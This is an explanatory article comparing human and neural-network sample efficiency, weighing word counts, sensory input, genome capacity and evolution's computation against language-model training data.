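# Whether humans learn from less data than neural networks once evolution and childhood are counted

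## What is being compared and how large the gap looks at first

Sample efficiency measures how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level on a task. Engineers use the term to compare machine learning algorithms, but it now also refers to the common observation that artificial neural networks, the trainable programs behind chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars, appear to need far more data than people do. A person encounters a few hundred million words at most while growing up, whereas companies train large language models, the networks that produce text, on tens of trillions. Some researchers take the difference as a sign that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) lacks a basic learning ability that brains have. Others reply that the comparison is lopsided because the network starts from random numbers and the person does not. Evolution shaped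 the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and a teenager who picks up a skill in an afternoon has already spent fifteen years looking, moving and talking.

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has hosted many of the people in this dispute, defines sample efficiency in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) as the amount of data a learner must see in a domain before it can work there fluently and competently. His definition doesn't specify what the learner had before it saw the data. Samuel Knoche argues in a LessWrong post, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), that this omission is most of the problem, because sample efficiency is "poorly defined without a specification of priors". A prior is anything that favours some solutions over others before the task's data arrive, whether the learner inherited it, acquired it earlier or had it built in by a designer.

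Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. A learner who already knows that two quantities, x and y, are linked by a straight line, y = ax + b, needs only two exact points to find the line. If y is 3 when x is 1, and 5 when x is 2, then a is 2 and b is 1, and the learner can work out without more data that y is 21 when x is 10.

A learner who allows any curve can't work out the other values from two points. For any number c, the curve y = 2x + 1 + c(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through the same two points, and at x = 10 its value is 21 + 72c, which could be anything. A third point fixes c but leaves another family of curves that fit all three points, and without any assumption, no finite number of points is enough. Suppose the learner assumes only that the curve never rises or falls by more than 5 for each unit of x. Each point then determines the curve to within 0.1 only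 for 0.02 of a unit on either side, so the learner needs 250 evenly spaced points to know every value between x = 0 and x = 10 that precisely.

That is two examples against 250 on the same task, and the whole difference lies in the prior. (A strong prior has its price. If the true rule bends, the learner who insists on a line will go on being wrong however many points it sees.)

The method of learning matters as well. A learner who solves the two equations gets the line at once. Another, equally sure that the rule is a line, might start from a = 0 and b = 0. For each point in turn, it moves b by a tenth of the error and a by a tenth of the error times x. After one pass over the two points, this learner has a = 1.12 and b = 0.71, so it predicts about 12 at x = 10 instead of 21. It eventually finds the right line by going over the same points again and again or by seeing many more of them.

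Sample efficiency therefore depends on the task, the prior and the learning method, and a count of examples alone describes none of them. The count also depends on whether earlier learning is included. Suppose the learner who needed two points had already worked through a thousand other problems, with two points each, and had found a straight line every time. It needed two examples to find this line given that experience, or 2,002 starting from nothing. Much of the disagreement about people and networks is over which kind of count to use.

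### How neural networks learn

The learner that nudges a and b is a tiny neural network. A full-size network is a formula with a vast number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Patel guesses that the largest current models have around 5 trillion. Training means repeatedly feeding in an example, comparing the output with the right answer, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

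A neural network trained from scratch starts with random weights. A language model's first and longest training stage is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. A token is the unit of text the model processes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about four characters. Fine-tuning then changes the pretrained model's weights by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

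Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described the usual procedure in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the result, and that single score is the training signal for every step. The model learns nothing until it has produced a solution to grade. This procedure requires many attempts, which are also a kind of data.

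All these kinds of training change the weights. In-context learning improves a trained model's performance on a task through examples or instructions in its input, without changing the weights. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, gave an example that matches the one above in his October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. Researchers trained a network on pairs of x and y that lie on a line. When they showed it some pairs and then a new x, it gave the y. Karpathy compares what a model holds in its weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in its input to working memory.

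The same model has at least two sample efficiencies. It needed trillions of tokens for pretraining, but afterwards it may learn an unfamiliar notation from one example in its input. Knoche's central point is that an architecture can look extremely inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a strong base. Which efficiency to compare with a human's depends on what one thinks the human started with.

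### The raw word count

The most familiar comparison leaves out all of that and sets words against tokens. Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour on average, which gives roughly 200 million by adulthood. This is generous, because at that rate 200 million words take 100,000 hours, or a little over fifteen hours a day for eighteen years, which is every waking hour. Knoche's figure of about 100 million words by the age of twelve is of the same order.

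For the machine side, Knoche lists the training totals of four open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Patel puts the gap at "close to a million fold", which would take about 200 trillion training tokens, five times the largest total in the table. He assumes that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so his figure comes from the upper part of that range. The bottom of the range, 10 trillion tokens, would give a factor of 50,000. He also treats a word as a token. English runs to about four tokens for every three words, so correcting for this would lower the factor for Qwen 3 from 180,000 to 135,000. Even with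 these corrections, and counting only words, the models get around a hundred thousand times more than a human does.

The factor compares how much text a model and a person have taken in. It doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is defined for the same level on the same task, because here the levels differ. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on contract law and organic chemistry, which no eighteen-year-old can do. Sutskever allows that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model, but adds that the fifteen-year-old knows it more deeply and doesn't make the sort of mistakes that models make. Knoche holds that language models were already better than people in 2022 at predicting the next token, the one task that pretraining exercises directly. To find out how much text a network needs to do what an ordinary teenager can do with language,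 one would have to limit its training to the number of words a teenager has encountered and then give both the same tests.

### Three ways of counting

The narrowest count of what a person takes in includes only words heard and read. A wider count includes everything sensed, since a child who learns the word "cup" has seen, held and dropped many cups. Patel puts the sensory total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the gap with Qwen 3 to a factor of between about a hundred and a few thousand. Knoche estimates that by age twelve, the eyes alone have sent a child's brain roughly fifteen times the information in a 40-trillion-token text corpus, which would reverse the gap. The two estimates of sensory input differ by a factor of a thousand or more, largely because there is no agreed way to convert what a person sees into tokens.

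The widest count adds evolution, which has no unit of data, not even a disputed one. A child inherits a genome, about three gigabytes by Patel's reckoning, and with it a brain that is ready to learn some things more easily than others, but it does not inherit its ancestors' experiences. One can think of natural selection as a slow outer loop that shapes the learner over many generations, and of learning within a lifetime as a fast inner loop. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *eLife*, distinguish this nested picture from the genetic algorithms that engineers have long used, in which a program scores a population of networks, keeps the best and copies them with random changes to the weights. Selection does all the optimising in such an algorithm, whereas in the nested picture it only sets the condition in which a network begins to learn, and learning does the rest.

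The contested part is how much the starting condition contains. In a set of lecture slides, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a scale from blank slate to strongly innate, and places animal brains towards the innate end and the usual AI approaches at the blank end. His examples include dam-building in beavers and burrowing in mice, which the young do not learn from their parents.

The choice of what to count also determines which machine is a fair comparison. If only words count, it is a language model that starts from random weights. If sensory input counts too, it should be a network trained on video and sound as well as text. If evolution counts, the better match for a person learning a new skill may be a pretrained model that adapts to a new task through fine-tuning or in context, because a network that starts from random weights has had nothing like evolution except its engineers'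 choice of design. Whether pretraining is a fair substitute for evolution is one of the main points in dispute.

### Less data, or a better method

People in this debate often treat two questions as one. The first is whether humans receive less data in total, once everything that shaped them is counted. The second is whether humans have a better learning method, one that would learn more than a network's if both started with the same prior and received the same data.

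Whether children learn from less data than language models is a separate question from whether they learn by a better method. A child might take in more data than any language model and still learn by a better method, if most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a second earlier. A child might also take in far less data without having a better method, because evolution had supplied a prior equivalent to "the rule is a straight line". Counting data helps answer only the first question. Answering the second requires comparing learners that have the same data and the same prior, which is much harder to do with a human being.

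Steven Byrnes, a researcher, thinks that brains run on better algorithms than today's networks. In his reply to Knoche, he agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's training data, since the teenager also has years of other experience. But he thinks that no known general-purpose algorithm would drive as well as a person even if it had the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, along with videos and books, followed by thirty hours of driving practice. A larger estimate of what the teenager has seen doesn't answer this argument, because the algorithm would have seen as much.

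Size is hard to classify as either prior or method. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, compared with Patel's 5 trillion weights, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level. If size explained the whole gap, people would still learn better from the same data, but matching them would not require a new principle of learning.

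### Who holds what

Sutskever thinks current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He grants that evolution may have given us a great deal for sight and movement, but he takes our skill at learning things as recent as mathematics and programming as a sign that people have a better learning method. Patel agrees, and believes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample efficient and that inheritance, the senses and the size of the brain cannot together explain the gap.

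Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that the difference is real. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he called it a genuine puzzle but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", by which he means a practical way to produce something with a lot built in when nobody knows how to run evolution itself. He is wary of drawing lessons from animals because they came about in such a different way.

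Knoche thinks that most of the gap disappears once the comparisons are fair, and that known techniques can mostly close the rest, usually by using more computation. He and Patel both stress how little information the genome can hold, but they reach different conclusions. Patel infers that evolution could have found the settings and goals of a learning process, but that the learning itself still has to happen within a lifetime. Knoche thinks people look so efficient partly because of innate rewards and biases in the brain's wiring, which might fit in a genome of that size.

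## How much learning the genome could carry

Evolution can only have helped people learn through what they inherit, and nearly all of that is DNA. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Picking one unit out of four takes two bits. The human genome is about 3.1 billion units long, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 0.78 gigabytes. Patel writes 3 gigabytes, which is about the size of a text file with one byte per letter, but four letters fit into a byte. (A child gets two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds very little.)

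If the brain has 150 trillion synapses, rather than Patel's figure of 100 trillion, the genome has about one bit for every 24,000 synapses. Patel's figure for a large language model is 5 trillion weights. Stored at two bytes each, they take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times what the genome can hold.

Much of the genome also seems to do nothing. Only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins, though other stretches control when and where genes are active. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the share under purifying selection at 7 percent or more, meaning that small changes there tend to reduce an organism's reproductive success. Seven percent of the genome is 49 megabytes, or about 80 average-length books, and much of that has nothing to do with brains. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who now runs Convergent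 Research, points out in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that we share many genes with yeast because so much of the genome goes towards having a working cell.

Peck and Waxman doubt the 49-megabyte figure itself. In their simple model, a population improves one mutation at a time until no single change would help. If the effect of every site depends on all the other sites, a genome of 5 million sites stops improving after about 17 helpful mutations. Any further single change would then do harm, so all 5 million sites count as under selection. That count gives 10 million bits, although almost the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start.

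The 49-megabyte estimate could also be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that selection can favour thousands of sites so weakly that none of them stands out. In one of their simulations, 1,000 such sites held less than a tenth of a bit each but 88 bits together. The estimate is therefore a rough guess, though 0.78 gigabytes is still a firm upper limit.

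The difference between humans and chimpanzees is smaller still. The first draft of the chimpanzee genome, from 2005, differed from the human genome at about 35 million single letters, roughly one in ninety, and in some inserted and deleted stretches. Most of these differences probably have no effect, and Marblestone thinks a tiny number of genes account for what is distinctive about human brains. Whatever lets people, but not chimpanzees, learn algebra has to fit into the differences that do have an effect. It looks more like an adjustment to existing machinery than a new store of knowledge.

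### The genomic bottleneck

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, used this kind of arithmetic in an argument about how brains get their wiring. He assumed 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one neuron among 100 billion. Specifying all 100 trillion targets, even without the strengths of the connections, would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

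The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection in the worm's nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Identifying each synapse's target takes just over 8 bits, so the whole list takes under 60,000 bits. The genome has about 100 million letters, at two bits each, and could hold that list more than 3,000 times over. The wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the next. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

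Patel and Zador draw nearly opposite lessons from this bottleneck. Patel argues that evolution can't have been our pretraining, because pretraining produces terabytes of weights and the genome holds less than a gigabyte. Zador thinks that compact rules are enough to produce most animal behaviour without learning, and that they also provide the scaffolding for fast learning. He suspects that the genome's limited capacity helps, because rules too short to store particulars have to be general. A bigger genome was possible, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times the size of ours. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) keep to Zador's view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, where they describe a genome that supplies rules and an overall layout. From these, development produces useful starting points, such as edge detectors in the visual cortex, before the animal learns any particular task.

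Karpathy said in his interview with Patel that evolution "has some way of encoding the weights of our neural nets in ATCGs". His example was zebras, which run within minutes of birth. He seemed to be ignoring the genome's limited capacity, but when Patel objected that the synapses wouldn't fit, Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights themselves. He described a "miraculous compression" that includes learning algorithms, so some of the learning happens during life.

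Even with that concession, he can still call pretraining "crappy evolution" because he thinks it does two separate things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the model learn in context and solve problems. He would like to keep the circuits and remove much of the knowledge. The genome might have been able to carry a compact set of such circuits, though it could never have carried an encyclopedia.

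### What a short rule can exclude

The counting argument rules out nearly all possible brain wirings, because there are at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion genomes of human length and about 2 to the power of 3.7 × 10^15 wiring lists. The wirings that a genome can produce may still be very good. A program of a few hundred characters can print a trillion digits of pi, and a bank of edge detectors that repeats across the whole field of view may similarly need only a short description. A program that prints a city's telephone directory, however, must be about as long as the compressed directory, and the same is roughly true of names, dates and the vocabulary of French.

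Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for recognising images, show how much a short rule can reduce what a network has to learn. Suppose one layer of a network turns a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels into another grid of the same size, where each output is a weighted sum of pixels. If every output has its own weight for every pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a little over a million. In a convolutional layer, each output might depend only on the 3 by 3 patch of pixels around it, with all outputs using the same nine weights. At 16 bits per weight, this rule reduces what the layer has to learn from 16.8 million bits to 144. The rule itself can be stated in about a hundred characters, or 800 bits.

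The saving in data is just as large. Suppose a learner has to work out a filter of this kind, such as one that marks vertical edges, from pairs of images before and after filtering. Without the rule, each output has 1,024 unknown weights and each pair gives only one equation for them, so the learner needs 1,024 pairs. With the rule, a single pair gives 1,024 equations for nine unknowns, which is enough to find them unless the image is nearly blank. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the rule would be just as short and would save almost a million examples.

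The size of the genome therefore limits how many different priors evolution could choose from, but not how many possibilities any one of them rules out. Brains can't literally share weights, since each synapse is a separate physical object, but the same growth rule can apply in every patch of tissue. Zador cites convolution as the sort of constraint one would expect evolution to build into animals.

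Patel is still right that a rule is different from stored weights. The rule in the example doesn't contain the nine weights, and a convolutional network recognises nothing before training, although it then learns quickly.

It may also be wrong to compare the genome with terabytes of weights. A newborn has learned little or nothing from the outside world, so its machine counterpart is an untrained network, which inherits only its engineers' code. A bare program that defines and trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, fits in a few hundred lines, perhaps 20 kilobytes without the general-purpose software it runs on. The 49 megabytes are more than 2,000 times as large. Most of them are for building and running a body, but the rest could hold a much more elaborate recipe for learning than engineers have written so far.

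### Rewards instead of weights

Marblestone guesses that much of the recipe consists of loss and reward functions, the formulas that score what a learner does and so determine what it learns. Engineers prefer simple ones, typically something like "predict the next token". He suspects that evolution produced a great many for different parts of the brain, and that they switch on at different stages of development, so that together they work as a curriculum.

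He relies here on a theory of Byrnes's, which divides the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part, in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains the inborn reactions. His example is fear of spiders. The steering part has its own crude senses, which can detect something small and dark skittering towards the body and trigger a flinch. Neurons in the amygdala then learn to predict the flinch from everything the cortex represents, and after a while the word "spider" sets them off too. The genome only had to specify how to detect the skittering thing and flinch, because learning extended the reaction to words, pictures and rooms where there might be spiders.

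Rewards of this kind would take up very little of the genome. Patel says a reward function is one line of Python. A thousand such lines, at 80 characters each, would take up 80 kilobytes, less than a five-hundredth of 49 megabytes.

Atlases of cell types in the mouse brain show many more kinds of neuron in the steering regions than in the cortex. A circuit that has to work without learning needs neurons with matching molecules on their surfaces, so that the right ones connect. Many inborn reactions would therefore require many kinds of cell, while the cortex can repeat a few kinds and rely on learning for the rest.

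This evidence is indirect, because the same regions control hunger, body temperature and breathing, and they would need specialised cells for those jobs whether or not they also guided learning in the cortex. Nobody knows how most of the cells connect. Marblestone calls his own idea a hunch, and when Patel asked how many letters of the genome the steering part takes up, he couldn't say. Patel also wondered whether the real difference lies in how brains represent sights, sounds and words. Marblestone thought that possible, and added that evolution may also have built assumptions into the wiring, such as that objects have surfaces.

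Even if he is right about the rewards, they may not explain sample efficiency. An inborn interest in faces, voices and the approval of knowledgeable people would lead a child to good examples, but it might not help the child learn much more from each one.

### How fast selection adds information

Selection may not have had time to fill the genome's capacity. Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a helpful gene variant. If half the animals die in every generation, and all the dead lack the variant, its share doubles each time, and after ten generations every animal has it. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed counting this as a gain of log2(1,024), or 10 bits, of information. J. B. S. Haldane had already shown that the number of deaths needed doesn't depend on how strong the selection is, and *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits Kimura with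 noticing that Haldane's measure of these deaths and the information gained are the same quantity. On this view, the rate of deaths a species can sustain limits how fast it can gain information. Kimura estimated that our ancestors had gained around 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian.

Yudkowsky makes the same argument with litters in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a pair has sixteen young and only two breed, selection has cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. Chance also decides which young die, so he takes about one bit per generation as a rough figure for mammals, shared by all the genes under selection in the species. Richard Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution* gives an even lower rate, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation.

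David MacKay calculated a much higher figure in chapter 19 of his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, a population that reproduces without sex gains about one bit per generation. Sex shuffles the genes of two parents, so one death can remove many bad variants at once. The gain then grows with the square root of the number of genes, reaching on the order of a hundred bits per generation for 10,000 genes. But MacKay assumed that each gene contributes to fitness independently, and Peck and Waxman note that interactions between genes are everywhere in real organisms.

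Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't need this assumption. They define information as how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution from what chance alone would produce. Each new generation draws its parents from the previous one, and selection biases every draw a little. For a population of N animals that reproduce sexually, the gain per generation is at most 2N × C bits, where C measures how unequal the animals' chances of becoming parents are. Kimura's and Worden's limits are lower by a factor of about N because they apply to selection so strong that the outcome is certain, which gains the least information for a given C. Selection that establishes a variant in a single generation gains one bit per unit of C, whereas weak selection that only improves the variant's odds can gain up to N bits.

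With N = 10,000 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could fill a tenth of the human genome's capacity in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection is strong and some reverses over time.

These limits matter most for the recent past. If our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago, about 240,000 generations have passed since. A limit of one bit per generation allows 30 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long magazine article, and a limit of 600 bits allows 18 megabytes. Both could hold only a small fraction of a pretrained model, but even 30 kilobytes is longer than a minimal program for training a transformer.

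### What evolution delivered and what it cost

All these figures measure the information that evolution delivered. The search that found it was enormous by comparison. Zador writes of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that training a network could as well be called "supervised evolution" as supervised learning, because it has to replace both evolution and the learning an animal does in its lifetime.

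Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated evolution's computation in a 2020 draft report that used biological comparisons to forecast advanced AI. Her "evolution anchor" multiplies the roughly 10^16 seconds since early nervous systems appeared by about 10^25 operations per second for all the nervous systems alive at one time, which gives 10^41 operations. Each factor could be wrong by several powers of ten, and the total leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation of evolution would also need. Cotra's central estimate for one human brain from birth to about age thirty was 10^24 operations. Training a model with 5 trillion weights on 36 trillion tokens takes about 10^27 operations if every weight is used for every token.

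The inherited information can be converted into an equivalent amount of text. Because English is predictable, it carries only about one bit per character, so at roughly four characters per token, 6.2 billion bits are equivalent to about 1.5 billion tokens. Adding the 200 million words that a person hears and reads brings the total to about 1.7 billion.

| What the comparison counts | Person | Language model | Result |
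|---|---|---|---|
| Words plus inherited information, in tokens | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | The person needs about 20,000 times less |
| Computation in one lifetime, in operations | 10^24 | 10^27 | The person needs about 1,000 times less |
| Computation including evolution, in operations | 10^41 | 10^27 | The person needs about 100 trillion times more |

Whether humans learn more efficiently than neural networks therefore depends on whether we count the lives of all their ancestors or only the information the genome delivers. The delivered information is the right measure of what a newborn brings to learning, because those ancestors' lives affect the child only through the genome they left. The gap in words between children and language models stays very large on this measure, even if we assume that every letter of the genome is about language.

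That doesn't show that people have a better learning method as well as a good prior. One bit of an inherited rule can replace far more than one bit of text, as 800 bits replaced a thousand pairs of images in the convolution example. And a short inherited rule that speeds up nearly all later learning is hard to distinguish from a learning algorithm. Patel credits people with a better algorithm and Knoche credits them with better biases, but both may be describing the same few megabytes of inherited information.

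The amount of computation evolution used matters instead for how hard it would be to find those megabytes again. If engineers had to repeat evolution's search, the 10^41 operations would be far more than they could run. But they don't always have to repeat it. For example, they developed convolution partly by copying the structure of the visual cortex.

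## How much data a child takes in

A newborn inherits less than a gigabyte of information and then spends years looking, listening and touching. Words are the easiest part of that experience to count, but for a long time researchers mostly extrapolated even the word counts. In the 1980s Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded 42 American families talking to their small children for an hour a month over three years. Transcribing and coding the recordings took another four years, and they had to estimate each child's whole day from a single hour.

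### Counting words

Researchers now often use LENA, a recorder that a child wears all day in a front pocket. Software sorts the sound into categories such as men, women, the child wearing the recorder, other children and television. It estimates the number of words from the consonants and vowels in nearby adult speech, without recognising the words themselves. On 70 hours of recordings that people had also transcribed, its estimates were on average 2 percent too low.

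Between 2006 and 2009, the LENA Foundation recorded 329 English-speaking families around Denver, each with a child between two months and four years old. The 3,213 twelve-hour recordings averaged about 12,700 adult words a day, or 1,060 an hour. The average didn't rise with age after the first few months. If it stayed the same through childhood, a child would hear about 56 million words by age twelve and 83 million by eighteen.

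Patel's assumption of 2,000 words an hour is nearly twice the Denver figure, though he also counts words that people read. It falls within the range of earlier studies, whose averages run from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour according to *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior*. The Denver figure understates the total because it leaves out reading, television and other children's speech. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, notes that most research on children's language has focused on adult speech, although children around the world regularly spend time with other children.

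Within two standard deviations of the Denver average, children heard between about 4,200 and 21,300 words a day, a fivefold range. Hart and Risley projected that by the age of four, children in poor families would have heard 30 million fewer words than the children of professionals. In Denver, the difference between children whose mothers had finished college and those whose mothers had the least education was about 4 million. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most and the least talkative 2 percent of families.

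The number of adult words a child heard accounted for at most 8 percent of the differences in children's language test scores, and the number of back-and-forth exchanges accounted for 9 to 14 percent. These correlations don't show that talk raised the scores, because talkative parents also pass on their genes, and children who speak well get more replies.

### Where adults rarely talk to infants

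American families may be unusual in how much they talk to babies. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Anthropologists sat among the houses in six villages and noted every half hour what each person was doing. They made 1,546 such notes on 24 infants in their first year, and in 18 of them someone was talking to the infant alone. That is about 0.7 minutes per daylight hour, compared with about four minutes for other people in the same places. One-on-one talk to children stayed below a minute an hour until they were four and reached four minutes only between the ages of eight and eleven.

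A 1972 study found about 10 minutes of speech an hour for middle-class infants in Boston, but part of the difference from the Tsimane figure comes from the method. The Boston observers counted every five-second stretch that contained any speech, while the Tsimane observers recorded what people were doing at one instant and left out talk to a group that included the child. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, later used day-long recordings with the Tsimane. Their estimate of all the speech around a child was four times higher when they included background, overlapping and non-linguistic sounds than when they counted only near and clear speech.

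*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports that Shipibo-Konibo children in the Peruvian Amazon heard 3.9 minutes an hour of speech directed at them, nearly half of it from other children, and 16 minutes of speech between other people. Tseltal Maya children in Mexico heard 3.6 minutes of speech directed at them and 21 minutes between other people. At 150 words a minute, 21 minutes is over 3,000 words an hour, about three times the Denver average. Whether Tseltal or American children hear more language therefore depends on whether speech between other people counts. LENA discards faint and overlapping speech, so a like-for-like count might change which group hears more.

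Speech that children overhear should probably count, at least partly, as data they take in. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* includes an experiment that used infants' gaze to test whether they recognised common nouns. The 21 Tseltal infants were between five and fifteen months old, and their mothers carried them on their backs for most of the day. Infants who learn words while rarely being spoken to must either pick them up from other people's conversations or need very few sentences addressed to them.

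These differences between children hardly affect the comparison with language models. The 83 million words a Denver child hears by age eighteen make about 110 million tokens, and Qwen 3 was trained on about 325,000 times as many. Even if a child heard ten times as much, the model's training data would still contain over 30,000 times as many tokens.

### Adding the senses

Yann LeCun, who did much of the early work on convolutional networks, thinks that comparing a model's training text with the words a child hears leaves out nearly everything the child learns from. In lecture slides from 2024, he assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them and that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, which gives a total of about 1,150 terabytes. LeCun compared this with a language model's 10 trillion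 training tokens, which take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. By his estimate, the four-year-old has received over fifty times as much data as the model.

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes (80 bits) a second for each optic nerve fibre is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from cells in the guinea pig retina while it was exposed to natural scenes, and calculated how much information each cell sent. They estimated that a human retina, with about a million such cells, sends around 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre. The two eyes see largely the same things, so if we assume that the second adds only about 20 percent, both eyes together send 12 million bits a second, compared with LeCun's 160 million. By the age of twelve a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so at this rate the total is 300 terabytes.

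In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses gather about a billion bits a second but that human behaviour conveys about 10. For example, a fast typist at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second, which is 10 bits a second at about one bit per letter. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in activities such as speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube.

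Patel counts in tokens instead. He puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, or between about 30 and 1,000 for every waking second. He doesn't explain how he converts experience into tokens, but his rate is close to the one existing models use for video. Google's Gemini 2.0, for example, sampled one frame a second, turned it into 258 tokens and added 32 for the sound. At that rate, a child's waking hours up to age twelve would come to 58 billion tokens.

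| What the count includes | Rate per waking second | Total by age twelve | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the senses, before any processing (Zheng and Meister) | 1 billion bits | 2 × 10^17 bits | 25 petabytes |
| Optic nerves, at LeCun's rate | 160 million bits | 3.2 × 10^16 bits | 4 petabytes |
| Optic nerves, at Koch and colleagues' rate | 12 million bits | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 300 terabytes |
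| All the senses, in model tokens (Patel) | 30 to 1,000 tokens | 6 to 200 billion tokens | 12 to 400 gigabytes |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 bits | 2 billion bits | 250 megabytes |
| Adult words, at the Denver rate | 0.3 words | 59 million words | 40 megabytes |

(The storage column allows two bytes for each of Patel's tokens and one bit for each letter of the adult words.)

Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which contain about 18 terabytes of information at one bit per letter. A twelve-year-old's total is about 1,400 times larger if we count the information that reaches the sense organs, and about 72,000 times smaller if we count only the information expressed in behaviour.

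### Why the totals disagree

Compression accounts for much of the difference. High-definition video takes up about 1.5 billion bits a second if every pixel of every frame is stored separately, but a streaming service can send it at about 5 million because most of each frame repeats the one before. The retina does something similar when it reduces the signal from its light-sensitive cells to what the optic nerve can carry, but a lot of repetition remains. A child who eats breakfast in the same kitchen every morning receives billions of bits from the table and the cupboards, and after the first week very few of them contain new information.

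A count in tokens also depends on choices such as the frame rate. Sampling one frame a second loses nearly all the information about how a ball bounces, while sampling thirty at the same detail produces thirty times as many tokens. Engineers choose a rate that makes a model useful and affordable, which has little to do with how much a child can learn from a second of looking.

The figure of 10 bits a second has a different weakness, because it measures what people do rather than what they learn. Someone who watches a two-hour film in silence produces almost no bits of behaviour but can tell a friend the plot afterwards. A twelve-year-old may therefore have learned more than 2 billion bits, though that figure does suggest how little of the incoming stream a person can act on at any moment.

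A better estimate of bits wouldn't settle the question either, because bits measure how unpredictable a signal is, not how much a learner can get from it. Television static is less predictable than a televised French lesson, so it contains more bits, even though a child can learn more from the lesson. How much a learner gets from a signal also depends on what the learner already knows. Someone who knows Tseltal understands much more of a Tseltal sentence than someone who doesn't, but the count of bits is the same for both.

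The comparison also has to count the same kinds of data for children and models. Byrnes points out that anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the images frontier models train on, not only the text. He would also put blind and deafblind people on the same chart.

### Growing up blind

Byrnes thinks that over 99 percent of the data going to the brain is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure and that how to calculate it is controversial. If he is right, a child blind from birth takes in roughly as much data by age twelve as a sighted baby does in its first six weeks. Yet blind people are about as capable as sighted people at tasks that don't depend on sight. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people, and infers that the billions of sensory tokens "are not really the thing making humans smart". Neither cites a study, but research on blind children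 mostly supports them.

In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who used the words "look" and "see" while still very young. When they told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds turned their faces upwards. When they said she could touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it lightly. Then they said she could look at it, and she ran her hands over it. She had picked up the word from people who used it for something she couldn't do, and had given it a sensible meaning of her own. Landau and Gleitman thought grammar had helped her, because verbs of perception appear in different kinds of sentence from verbs such as "hold" and "give".

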